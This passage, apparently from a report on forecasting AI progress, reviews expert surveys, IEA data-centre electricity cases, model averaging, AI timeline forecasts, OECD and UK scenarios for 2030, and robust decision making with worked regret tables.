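The result is less general than it looks. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so any effect of the difference between them counts as uncertainty within a scenario. Respondents may also have imagined different things when they read the same scenario description. The analysis caps growth at 10%, which limits the influence of respondents who expect explosive growth.

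More importantly, the 5% depends on the economists' view that rapid AI progress would raise growth by only about one percentage point. If it raised growth by ten points instead, with the same probabilities and the same spread within scenarios, the choice of scenario would account for about 85% of the variance. The survey shows that capability explains little of the spread if most economists are right about how the economy works. Someone who expects explosive growth could accept every probability in the table and still conclude that capability matters most.

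The sample also has limits. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and the economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited. The survey took about eight hours on average, which probably made the answers more careful but also discouraged many people from taking part. Reweighting by experience and location made little difference to the results, but it can't correct for any unusual interest in AI among the participants.

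### Forecasting electricity for data centres

Energy planners need to forecast how much electricity AI will use. A company can open a data centre in two to three years, but power lines and power stations often take longer to build, so planners have to act before they know what the demand will be.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, starts from industry projections of how many servers manufacturers will ship. It then allows for limits on supply and for the power each server uses. In IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, part of a 2025 report, data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. The Base Case reaches 945 TWh in 2030, and the IEA extends it to about 1,200 TWh in 2035. These figures cover all data centres, including those that do no AI work. Three other cases change the assumptions:

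| Case | Main differences from the Base Case | Demand in 2035 | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, a stronger supply chain, more flexible siting and operation | over 1,700 TWh | 4.4% |
| Base | – | about 1,200 TWh | about 3% |
| High Efficiency | Faster efficiency gains in software, hardware and buildings | about 970 TWh | 2.6% |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks, tight supply chain | about 700 TWh | under 2% |

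The highest case is about 2.4 times the lowest. The IEA does not assign probabilities to the cases, so planners can't treat this range as a probability interval.

The cases differ mostly in their parameters. The High Efficiency Case lowers the electricity needed for a given service, while the Lift-Off Case raises the speed of adoption and construction. The Headwinds Case comes closer to a structural change. Demand stops growing after 2030 because efficiency gains offset the growing use of servers, and local bottlenecks delay new capacity. In a model where the grid sets the limit rather than customer demand, extra demand for AI lengthens the queue for new capacity without increasing electricity use.

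The High Efficiency Case also includes the structural assumption that demand for AI services stays constant while each service uses less electricity. But greater efficiency makes AI cheaper, so people may use more of it. If use rose by 24%, the whole saving in 2035 would disappear.

A forecast that varies efficiency and adoption separately will miss cases where one drives the other, and recent data suggest that this matters. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from 2026, reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Yet energy consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If energy per task fell exactly tenfold, they used enough energy to do 15 times as many of the previous year's tasks. Part of the growth came from new uses, such as video generation and AI agents, which can need hundreds or thousands of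 times as much energy per request as simple text.

Total demand has so far followed the projections. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and projects 950 TWh for 2030. The newer *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh under its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The projection would be higher without shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment, which the agency expects to last for years.

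Three central forecasts fall between 945 and 1,000 TWh, but they come from one institution using similar methods, so their closeness is weak evidence that the uncertainty is small. One year of good agreement is also weak evidence about 2035. Starting from 485 TWh, demand would have to grow by an average of 9.5% a year to reach the Base Case in 2035, 13.4% to reach Lift-Off and 3.7% to reach Headwinds. All three rates are below the 17% growth in 2025. If demand kept growing at 17% for ten years, it would reach about 2,330 TWh, well above the highest case.

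All four cases therefore assume that growth slows. This is sensible given the bottlenecks, but it means the cases share an assumption, as the oil forecasts of 1980 did. The IEA now sees a possible path above its earlier cases after 2030, if investment removes the bottlenecks and energy-intensive uses spread quickly.

Even the figure for current demand is partly a model output. Data-centre companies disclose little, so the IEA estimates demand from server shipments and satellite images of 93 large AI sites, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. The Turkish broadcaster also puts the world's total data-centre capacity at 120 gigawatts, with another 120 expected by 2030. If today's data centres ran at full power all year, they would use about 1,050 TWh, more than twice their estimated consumption in 2025. A grid planner who treats capacity as consumption would therefore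 overestimate annual demand by a factor of two, although the peak load on a local grid may be closer to capacity.

AI can also raise energy use outside data centres by making the economy grow. The IEA estimates that this would add 1–4% to global energy demand in 2035. It based the estimate partly on adding up productivity gains task by task, the same kind of structure Acemoglu uses. If the economy grew by 18% a year, that range would be far too low, and modelling servers in more detail would not correct it.

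## Combining models, expert judgement and past accuracy

A planner whose forecasts contradict each other can pick one, combine them, or ask experts for an overall judgement. Picking one sets the uncertainty between models to zero. Model averaging keeps that uncertainty by giving each model a weight and mixing their probabilities:

P(*y*) = *w*₁P₁(*y*) + *w*₂P₂(*y*) + … + *wₖ*Pₖ(*y*)

Here *y* is an event, such as an AI completing month-long tasks by the end of 2028. P₁(*y*) is the probability of *y* under the first model, and the weights add up to 1. In an invented example, the event has a 30% chance under an exponential curve, 80% under an accelerating curve and 5% under a saturating curve. With equal weights, the average is about 38%.

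Forecasters should average the models' probabilities rather than their dates. If one model puts a milestone in 2028 and another in 2040, each give or take a year, the average date is 2034, which has almost no probability under either model. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution with two peaks. This method also works when one model implies that the milestone will never arrive. If that model has a weight of 30%, the combined probability that the milestone has arrived never rises above 70%, so the forecast may have a median date but has no 80th percentile.

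### Where the weights come from

In Bayesian model averaging, the forecaster starts with a prior weight for each model, multiplies it by the probability of the data under that model, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If two models start with equal weights and the data are three times as probable under one of them, the weights become 75% and 25%. Very flexible models tend to end up with less weight because they spread their probability over many possible outcomes, leaving little for any one of them.

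Other methods weight models by how well they predict results left out of the fit. One version makes the weight proportional to *e* raised to the model's leave-one-out score. A model that scores 3 points higher than another then gets about 20 times the weight. But that difference is an estimate, and if its standard error is 4 points, the true difference could easily be anywhere from −1 to 7, and the ratio of the weights anywhere from 0.4 to 1,100.

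When models fit about equally well, as the four curves fitted to METR's time horizons did, the weights stay close to their starting values. In the invented example, someone who began with 70% on the accelerating curve, 20% on the exponential and 10% on the saturating curve would report a chance of about 62%. Someone who began with 20%, 60% and 20% would report 35%. Both used the same models and data, so the difference comes entirely from their prior beliefs.

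An average of several models' forecasts leaves out any model that nobody has built, and it can't show how two effects interact if each appears in a different model. In climate economics, Cai describes models in which including either long-run economic risk or a possible climate tipping point raised the estimated social cost of carbon emissions, but including both raised it no further than including one. Researchers had to build a model with both effects to find this out.

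Some forecasters add a catch-all, which is a probability that none of their models is right. Ajeya Cotra, for example, reserved 10% for the possibility that all six of her biological estimates were too low. A catch-all has no equations, so the forecaster still has to judge how likely the event is in that case.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this judgement into a formula. A calculation gives the probability of an event X only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is:

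P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a company's model gives a 1% chance that its new AI system will enable a major cyberattack. A regulator thinks there is an 80% chance that the model is right, and would estimate the risk at 10% if it is wrong. Her overall estimate should be 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 2.8%. More than two thirds of this comes from the case in which the model is wrong. If the company refined its model and halved its estimate, hers would fall only to 2.4%.

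The 10% is the hardest number to defend, because it applies when the regulator has no model to rely on. Replacing it with 3% gives a total of 1.4%, and 30% gives 6.8%. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to know these terms accurately, but show that even crude values can change the conclusion. In their example, the risk of catastrophe given in a report is one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million.

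The correction matters most for probabilities near 0 or 1, where almost any alternative is less extreme. If a forecaster is 80% confident in a model and would say 50% without it, the model's 99% becomes 89%, while its 40% becomes 42%. In a timeline forecast, the correction therefore matters most in the tails, such as a model's 1% chance of AGI next year.

Ord and colleagues consider the usual distinction between parameter and model uncertainty too crude for judging whether an argument is sound, because it leaves out calculation mistakes and failures of the background theory. They instead multiply three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. With invented values of 95%, 80% and 90%, the argument has a 68% chance of being sound.

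Mistakes in calculation are common. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use. In AI forecasting, the AI Futures Project found a bug in its *AI 2027* simulation that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The group also realised it had unknowingly built in the assumption that software improvements never get harder to find. Trying other parameter values would not have fixed either problem.

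A second argument for a forecast helps if it would fail only for different reasons than the first. If two independent arguments each have a 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 4%. But many AI timeline models extend the same METR data, so a fault in that data would affect all of them.

### From model output to a stated forecast

The table shows how Lifland (in December 2025) and his colleague Brendan Halstead (in 2026) used their judgement to adjust the output of the AI Futures Project's model. An automated coder is an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding, and superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

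| Forecaster and quantity | Model output | Stated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: median date of an automated coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland: 90th percentile of that date | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland: superintelligence less than 1 year later | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland: superintelligence less than 3 years later | 43% | 60% |
| Halstead: automated coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| Halstead: automated coder by January 2035 | nearly 90% | 80% |

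Lifland adjusted the model's forecast so that automated coding arrives later but progress after it is faster. He expected faster progress because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and he thought this omission outweighed the unknown problems that might slow it.

Halstead thought the model was too confident. His figures match the formula for unsound arguments if he gave the model an 80% chance of being sound, and otherwise gave an automated coder a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. He did not describe his reasoning that way, and other values would fit too, but the example shows that a ten-point adjustment can represent a 20% chance that the model is unsound.

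In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range in both directions. He gave a 9% chance of dramatic change by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050. He considered, among other things, whether the time-horizon trend was superexponential or exponential. According to the AI Futures Project, switching from superexponential to exponential growth made his date for an automated coder five years later, 2034. An exponential with the faster doubling time of recent years gave 2030.

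In 2026 the group added two more methods of estimating when an automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date, and he became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three and they feed into the same larger model. The group acknowledged that its existing views might have subconsciously biased its choices.

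The group also clarified that these forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Its documents had previously implied that the forecasters allowed for government intervention and other delays, but some forecasters had assumed no such delays. A planner who expects regulation to slow AI down should therefore expect later dates than the group gives.

### Very broad timelines

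These adjusted forecasts span decades. Lifland's 80% interval for an automated coder runs from mid-2027 to 2085. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. His forecast implied a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later.

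A good argument for ranges this broad is that well-informed people have disagreed about AI timelines for years, and no track record shows which of them to trust. Anyone with a narrow range has to believe that most of the others are wrong. Many of the others have wide ranges themselves, so a mixture of their views is wider still. A range that wide would still be informative. Kokotajlo's forecast, for example, puts more than 60% on the current and next presidential terms.

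Readers tend to remember a single year. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. That median had moved later by publication, though the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

The most likely year can come well before the median, because these distributions have long right tails. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. One critic suggested that a 20-year range in the title of *AI 2027* would have made the uncertainty harder to ignore. That seems right, since only the detailed story needs specific dates.

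### Surveys as mixtures of unstated models

A survey of experts is also a mixture of models, though the experts rarely state their models. Each respondent has some picture of how AI develops, and the survey usually weights all respondents equally.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Because occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that the two wordings make people think about different obstacles.

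*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows in a reanalysis that the form of the question also affects the answers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a given probability. For machines that outperform humans at every task, their median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, and their median was 30% at 20 years and 50% only at 40 years.

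The published results average the respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median probability instead and merged the questions about tasks and occupations. (His table gives 2110 rather than 2116 for occupations.)

| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
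| Both merged, median of probabilities | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged forecast has 55 years between its 20% and 80% points, compared with 79 for tasks and 792 for occupations. Merging two sets of answers that disagree should not increase certainty. It does here mainly because a median ignores how far away the extreme answers are. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean for this purpose. Averaging the years themselves would not work, though, because some respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years.

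Any single average also hides how divided the respondents are. On whether full automation of labour will be possible by 2080 or 2100, one large group gives probabilities near zero and another gives probabilities near 100%, so few respondents hold a view close to the average.

Interviews can reveal where experts' models diverge. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers largely agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and gradually turn from an assistant into an autonomous AI developer, but disagreed about what would happen after that. Interviewing more people would not settle this disagreement, because it concerns how the feedback loop of AI developing AI works.

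AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey in the series, from 2024. Its title sums up the findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent forecasts, made in April and May 2026 by a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

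The 2050 date is a conditional forecast. If the median answers were one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be 80% × 50%, or 40%. It would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

The panel also decides by majority opinion when AGI has arrived, so respondents have to forecast each other's judgement as well as the technology. The institute once asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress was the closest match to reality. The average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then changed the wording after criticism. The expected share can differ from the probability because someone who considers the scenario impossible may still expect a few colleagues to claim that it has happened.

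### How past forecasts have done

Past accuracy could help planners decide which forecasters to trust, but the evidence is mixed. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked AI Impacts' first survey against events. He judged that the experts had expected nine milestones on narrow tasks by the time of his review and that ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). The score would have been worse if every forecast had been later by a factor of 1.5 (0.26) or sooner by the same factor (0.29).

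Levermore calls this a fairly good performance. The forecasts had no large bias in either direction, but the experts did only modestly better than someone who answered 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25. The score also depended on Levermore's own judgement, worsening from 0.19 to 0.21 when he changed his mind about two milestones. He also warns that accuracy on these near-term questions may be a weak guide to accuracy on long-term ones.

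As a group, forecasters made predictions for 2025 that were somewhat too high, but a review published by Epoch AI argues that this should not change their views much. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, so benchmark results can provide some evidence about which group is right. But someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to human-level AI can expect high scores and still expect it to come late.

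The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which exceeded the public's median more than seven months before the end of the forecast period. If the record doubled every four months, it would pass the expert and superforecaster medians in another two to three weeks.

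One outcome above the median proves little, since half of all outcomes should be above it. It is more telling that the experts' answers don't fit together well. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year means the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that rate it would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert expected this in 2030. The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or they may not have compared their answers.

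In 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and estimated that real progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The group considered the scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 very accurate. It rated the account of mid-2026 lower because China had apparently not brought its AI projects together under state control as the scenario described.

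This is a respectable record for such a detailed scenario. But summarising pace in a single figure assumes that events are following the scenario's path and differ only in speed. The most disputed part of that path, in which progress accelerates enormously after AI takes over coding, is not predicted to have happened yet. Accurate predictions up to 2026 are weak evidence for this acceleration, because a forecaster who expected steady growth could have predicted many of the same early results.

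### Checking stated intervals

To test a forecaster's 80% intervals, one can collect the forecasts that have come due and check whether about 80% of the intervals contained the outcome. The test is weak with few forecasts. Even if a forecaster's intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time on average, there is a 12% chance that six or fewer out of ten will do so. With 50 independent forecasts, the chance of 30 or fewer is below 0.1%.

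AI forecasts are rarely independent, since one unexpectedly good model can push a dozen benchmark scores above their forecast intervals at once. If the hits and misses of 50 forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as two independent forecasts.

A forecaster can also pass this test by making every interval very wide. A better measure is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, with lower scores being better. For an 80% interval, the standard penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval.

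| Stated 80% interval | Score if the milestone comes in 2030 | Score if it comes in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 to 2028 | 22 | 222 |
| 2027 to 2035 | 8 | 158 |
| 2027 to 2085 | 58 | 58 |

A very broad range scores much worse than a narrow one if AI arrives soon, but much better if it arrives late. If 2030 and 2050 were the only possible dates, the broadest range would have the best expected score whenever the probability of 2050 was above one in three.

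Planners can't yet run this test properly on long-range AI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks both resolved forecasts for calibration and independent validation of its influential models. Most of the important dates are years away, and forecasters often replace their models before those dates arrive. Benchmarks can also reach their limits before a forecast comes due. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies compare forecasts with outcomes, but those institutions would need access to the companies' best systems. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems most capable of coding or AI research for internal use. Outsiders could then be unable to record whether anyone had forecast a milestone correctly.

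## Planning with scenarios when probabilities are disputed

Combining forecasts requires a weight for each model, and under deep uncertainty analysts cannot agree on the weights. Governments often plan instead with scenarios, which describe possible futures without assigning them probabilities. The OECD and the British government each published a set of AI scenarios for 2030 within months of each other in 2026.

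### The OECD's four paths

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), offers four scenarios as a baseline for thinking about how AI might develop. The paper does not represent the OECD's official views. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics, and used evidence available up to October 2025.

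In the four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each scenario includes AI scores from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, creativity and the control of robots, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. Those scores are unchanged in 2030 in the stalled scenario. In the accelerating scenario, AI reaches 5 on seven abilities by then and 4 on the two that involve physical work.

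To make the scenarios more concrete, Hobbs and colleagues extrapolated METR's time horizons. For software they started from a 50% horizon of 137 minutes that doubles every seven months, and changed only what happens to the doubling time:

| Path | Assumption | 50% software horizon in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
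| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Continues | Every doubling takes seven months | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | The cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

These are 24-hour days, so a 24-day horizon means 576 hours of human work, or about three and a half months in a full-time job. Someone who reads it as 24 working days will underestimate it by a factor of three.

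The dates depend heavily on the assumed change in doubling time, and Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure relatively arbitrary. They calculate that the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling took 30% less time than the last, in 2034 if each took 3% less, and in 2037 if the doubling time never changed. The extrapolations for other kinds of work are even weaker. The horizon for using a computer's visual interface was about two minutes, and it would pass a month by 2030 if it doubled roughly every four months, a rate estimated from little data.

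The paper assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios because its authors thought the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. But when asked what AI would be able to do in 2030, the experts described abilities that matched the slowing and continuing scenarios, though all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

Hobbs and colleagues also thank the writing team of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, for discussions and input. Yoshua Bengio, who leads that review, was one of their nine interviewees. So if the Safety Report's 2026 edition and the OECD paper give policymakers a similar range of paths, their agreement does not independently confirm that the range is right.

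### Five futures for the British government

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) starts from six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter a great deal and are hard to predict: AI's capability, who controls and can use it, its security, its adoption, its effect on jobs, and cooperation between countries.

The method dates from 2023, when the office worked with more than 70 experts and used five uncertainties. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The office compared every outcome with every other and removed implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office made the effect on jobs a separate uncertainty, rewrote the scenarios and added a more optimistic one.

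AI progress slows in two of the five current scenarios, continues in two, and accelerates sharply in one. In both scenarios where progress continues, AI can do most tasks that a remote worker could. In "Augmented Growth", people stay involved in most of the work and unemployment is stable. In "Transformation Economy", firms automate whole roles, unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. An employment ministry can therefore test a retraining programme against two very different labour markets without settling how capable AI will be.

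The Government Office for Science chose not to assess how likely each scenario is. It also left out any UK government response, so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

Choosing scenarios still involves judgements about what is plausible. Even at the lowest capability score, AI is much more capable than the systems of mid-2026, and in both slow scenarios the slowdown comes after 2028. A department that used only this set would never test a plan against an earlier plateau, which Hobbs and colleagues consider possible. In its scenarios, the office also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption. It acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption, but none of the five scenarios explores that combination in detail.

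### Scenarios overtaken by events

For software, the stalled OECD path was out of date almost immediately. It capped the time horizon at about four hours, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper came out. Part of the gap comes from METR's change of task suite in January, which raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55%. Raising the cap by the same proportion gives about seven hours. Some reanalyses put Opus 4.6 close to that, but Claude Mythos Preview is well above it, at 16 hours or more.

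Software progress has run ahead of all four paths. In October 2026, one year after the starting point, the accelerating path reaches about 8 hours, or 12 after the same adjustment, but the best models can reportedly complete tasks that take a person a working week, or about 40 hours. That is close to the 48 hours that the slowing path reaches in mid-2030.

A scenario in which the best AI of 2030 closely resembles that of 2025 is therefore no longer tenable for software. Progress could still plateau later, and Hobbs and colleagues mention that it could be rapid until 2027 and then stall. A planner can therefore keep the stalled scenario by raising the capability level at which progress stops.

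The new measurements do not confirm the accelerating scenario either, which requires human-level creativity, social skills and continual learning as well as better programming. All of the British scenarios are still tenable, partly because they were written later by people who already knew about the 12-hour estimate.

### Whether a plan needs probabilities

Critics of scenarios without probabilities can point out that setting a budget requires some view of what is likely. Suppose a defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage, but only if AI progress accelerates. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the probability of acceleration is above 5%. A finance minister cannot learn from a vivid description of that future whether the probability is 1% or 30%.

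Scenarios published without probabilities can still imply them. Readers who treat the scenarios in each set as equally likely would give a take-off a 20% chance under the five British scenarios and acceleration a 25% chance under the four OECD paths, simply because of how many scenarios each team wrote. The Government Office for Science also expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, although one of its scenarios describes the opposite. This is a judgement about likelihood, but without a number, readers cannot tell how strong it is or check it later.

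Defenders reply that a disputed probability gives false precision. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) criticize governments for ranking risks by likelihood and impact and preparing for those ranked highest. They note that the UK's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year. A new kind of AI risk could easily be left out because nobody has the data to estimate its likelihood.

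Their main example is pandemic influenza, which topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The register correctly listed a pandemic as a serious risk but wrongly described what it would be like, and the country's preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. This is a better argument for preparing for a wider range of pandemics than for abandoning probabilities.

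It often helps to find the probability at which the decision would change. In the cyberattack example, that probability is 5%, so an official who puts the chance of acceleration at 10% and one who puts it at 40% can both support the $1 billion defence. They would need to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fell on opposite sides of 5%.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for finding policies that work acceptably across many futures. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) contrasts it with "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials agree on a forecast and then choose the best policy for it. He argues that when the forecast is contested, this approach leads either to gridlock or to plans that fail if the forecast is wrong.

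Suppose a government wants to protect hospitals and power grids from AI-enabled cyberattacks. It would work through five steps:

1. List the policies it could adopt, including doing little.
2. Run each policy through many models of the future. Four paths for AI capability, five speeds of adoption by criminals, five levels of damage per attack and three rates of improvement in defences give 300 cases.
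3. Find the conditions under which each policy fails. A plan to train more security staff might work in most cases but fail whenever attacks improve faster than people can finish the training.
4. Revise the policies to remove those weaknesses, and run them again.
5. Choose warning signs that would show that a dangerous set of conditions is approaching, and decide in advance what to do when they appear.

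The 300 cases are meant to show what a policy's failures have in common. If a policy fails in 60 of them, that does not mean it has a 20% chance of failing, because the cases are not a Monte Carlo sample and nobody has said that they are equally likely. The government still has to decide what counts as failure, which is a value judgement. The method also can't reveal a weakness that appears only in a future nobody included.

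### A regret table

A small version of this analysis uses regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same future. The table below uses invented figures to show each policy's total cost in billions of dollars, including spending and damage from attacks, with regret in brackets.

| Policy | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
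| Wait | 1 (0) | 4 (0) | 20 (9) | 60 (42) | 42 |
| Expand in stages | 3 (2) | 5 (1) | 11 (0) | 25 (7) | 7 |
| Build everything now | 10 (9) | 11 (7) | 13 (2) | 18 (0) | 9 |

Waiting is the cheapest policy if progress stalls or slows, but it costs $42 billion more than the best policy if progress accelerates. Expanding in stages costs at most $7 billion more than the best policy in any scenario. No other option has a lower maximum regret, so a government that wants to minimize its largest regret would choose it.

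Adding probabilities can change the choice. The next table gives the expected cost of each policy for three officials with different beliefs:

| Chance of stalling, slowing, continuing, accelerating | Wait | Expand in stages | Build everything now | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 43%, 6%, 1% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 10.7 | Wait |
| 25% each | 21.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 | Expand in stages |
| 5%, 15%, 40%, 40% | 32.7 | 15.3 | 14.6 | Build everything now |

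The officials can choose without exact probabilities. If the other three paths are equally likely, the chance of acceleration must be above 42% for building everything now to have a lower expected cost than expanding in stages.

A regret table still depends on judgements about which futures to take seriously. Suppose someone adds a fifth path, with superintelligence by 2028, in which waiting costs $200 billion, expanding in stages costs $150 billion and building now costs $60 billion. The largest regret from expanding in stages rises to $90 billion, and building now becomes the best choice. Adding that path changes the decision in the same way whether its probability is 20% or one in a million.

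Adding a policy that nobody would adopt can also change the rule's choice. Suppose an emergency programme costs $10 billion if progress accelerates but $35–40 billion on every other path. Its largest regret is $39 billion, so the government rejects it. But because the programme costs so little under acceleration, the largest regret from expanding in stages rises to $15 billion, and the rule again favours building now.

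For these reasons, the table is more useful for improving policies than for choosing between them mechanically. Expanding in stages does worst when progress accelerates, because the extra defences arrive late. The government could approve the later funding and legal powers in advance. Suppose this adds $1 billion to the cost on the first three paths but cuts the cost under acceleration from $25 billion to $20 billion. The policy's largest regret then falls from $7 billion to $3 billion.

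The revision also reduces the disagreement. The official who gave acceleration a 40% chance now prefers the staged policy too, at an expected cost of $13.9 billion. The official who expects progress to stall or slow would still rather wait, so the choice still depends on the disputed probabilities.

Mengesha and colleagues applied a simpler form of this approach to AI crises. They divided crises into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, they chose scenarios to cover every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended, because a hand-picked list can distort a plan. In the United States, for example, 12 of the 15 scenarios used to develop a national list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism.

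They then rated the abilities a government would need in each scenario. Most of their decision rules ranked these abilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If this held more widely, governments could start building those abilities before agreeing on probabilities. However, a rule that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright ranked containing the deployment of an AI system first and mobilising institutions near the bottom.

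These results are only a demonstration. The team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two raters for each. When several scenarios fit the same combination of features, the team chose the more severe one, and most of its scenarios fit the British take-off future better than they fit the slow futures. The ranking therefore depends partly on assuming that AI will become very capable.

### Triggers, conditional forecasts and outside checks

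In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. Military planners already prepare for serious contingencies without agreeing on the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues also recommend triggers, which are observable events that make a government reassess its plans. For example, officials should revisit plans that assume slow progress if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

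The software trigger may be close to being met. If the best models can do a week of human work and the horizon doubles every four months, they will reach two weeks in another four months. The research trigger is harder to use because outsiders cannot see most of the evidence from inside AI companies. Both triggers are based on a level of capability. A trigger based on a break in the trend would take longer to confirm, since one surprising model could be a one-off jump rather than a lasting change.

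Different decisions also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would tie safety measures to what AI can do and workforce policy to observed changes in employment and productivity. This makes sense because AI capabilities and their economic effects can appear years apart. But triggers cost money to maintain, and Mengesha warns that false alarms damage the triggers' credibility and create pressure to relax them, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed.

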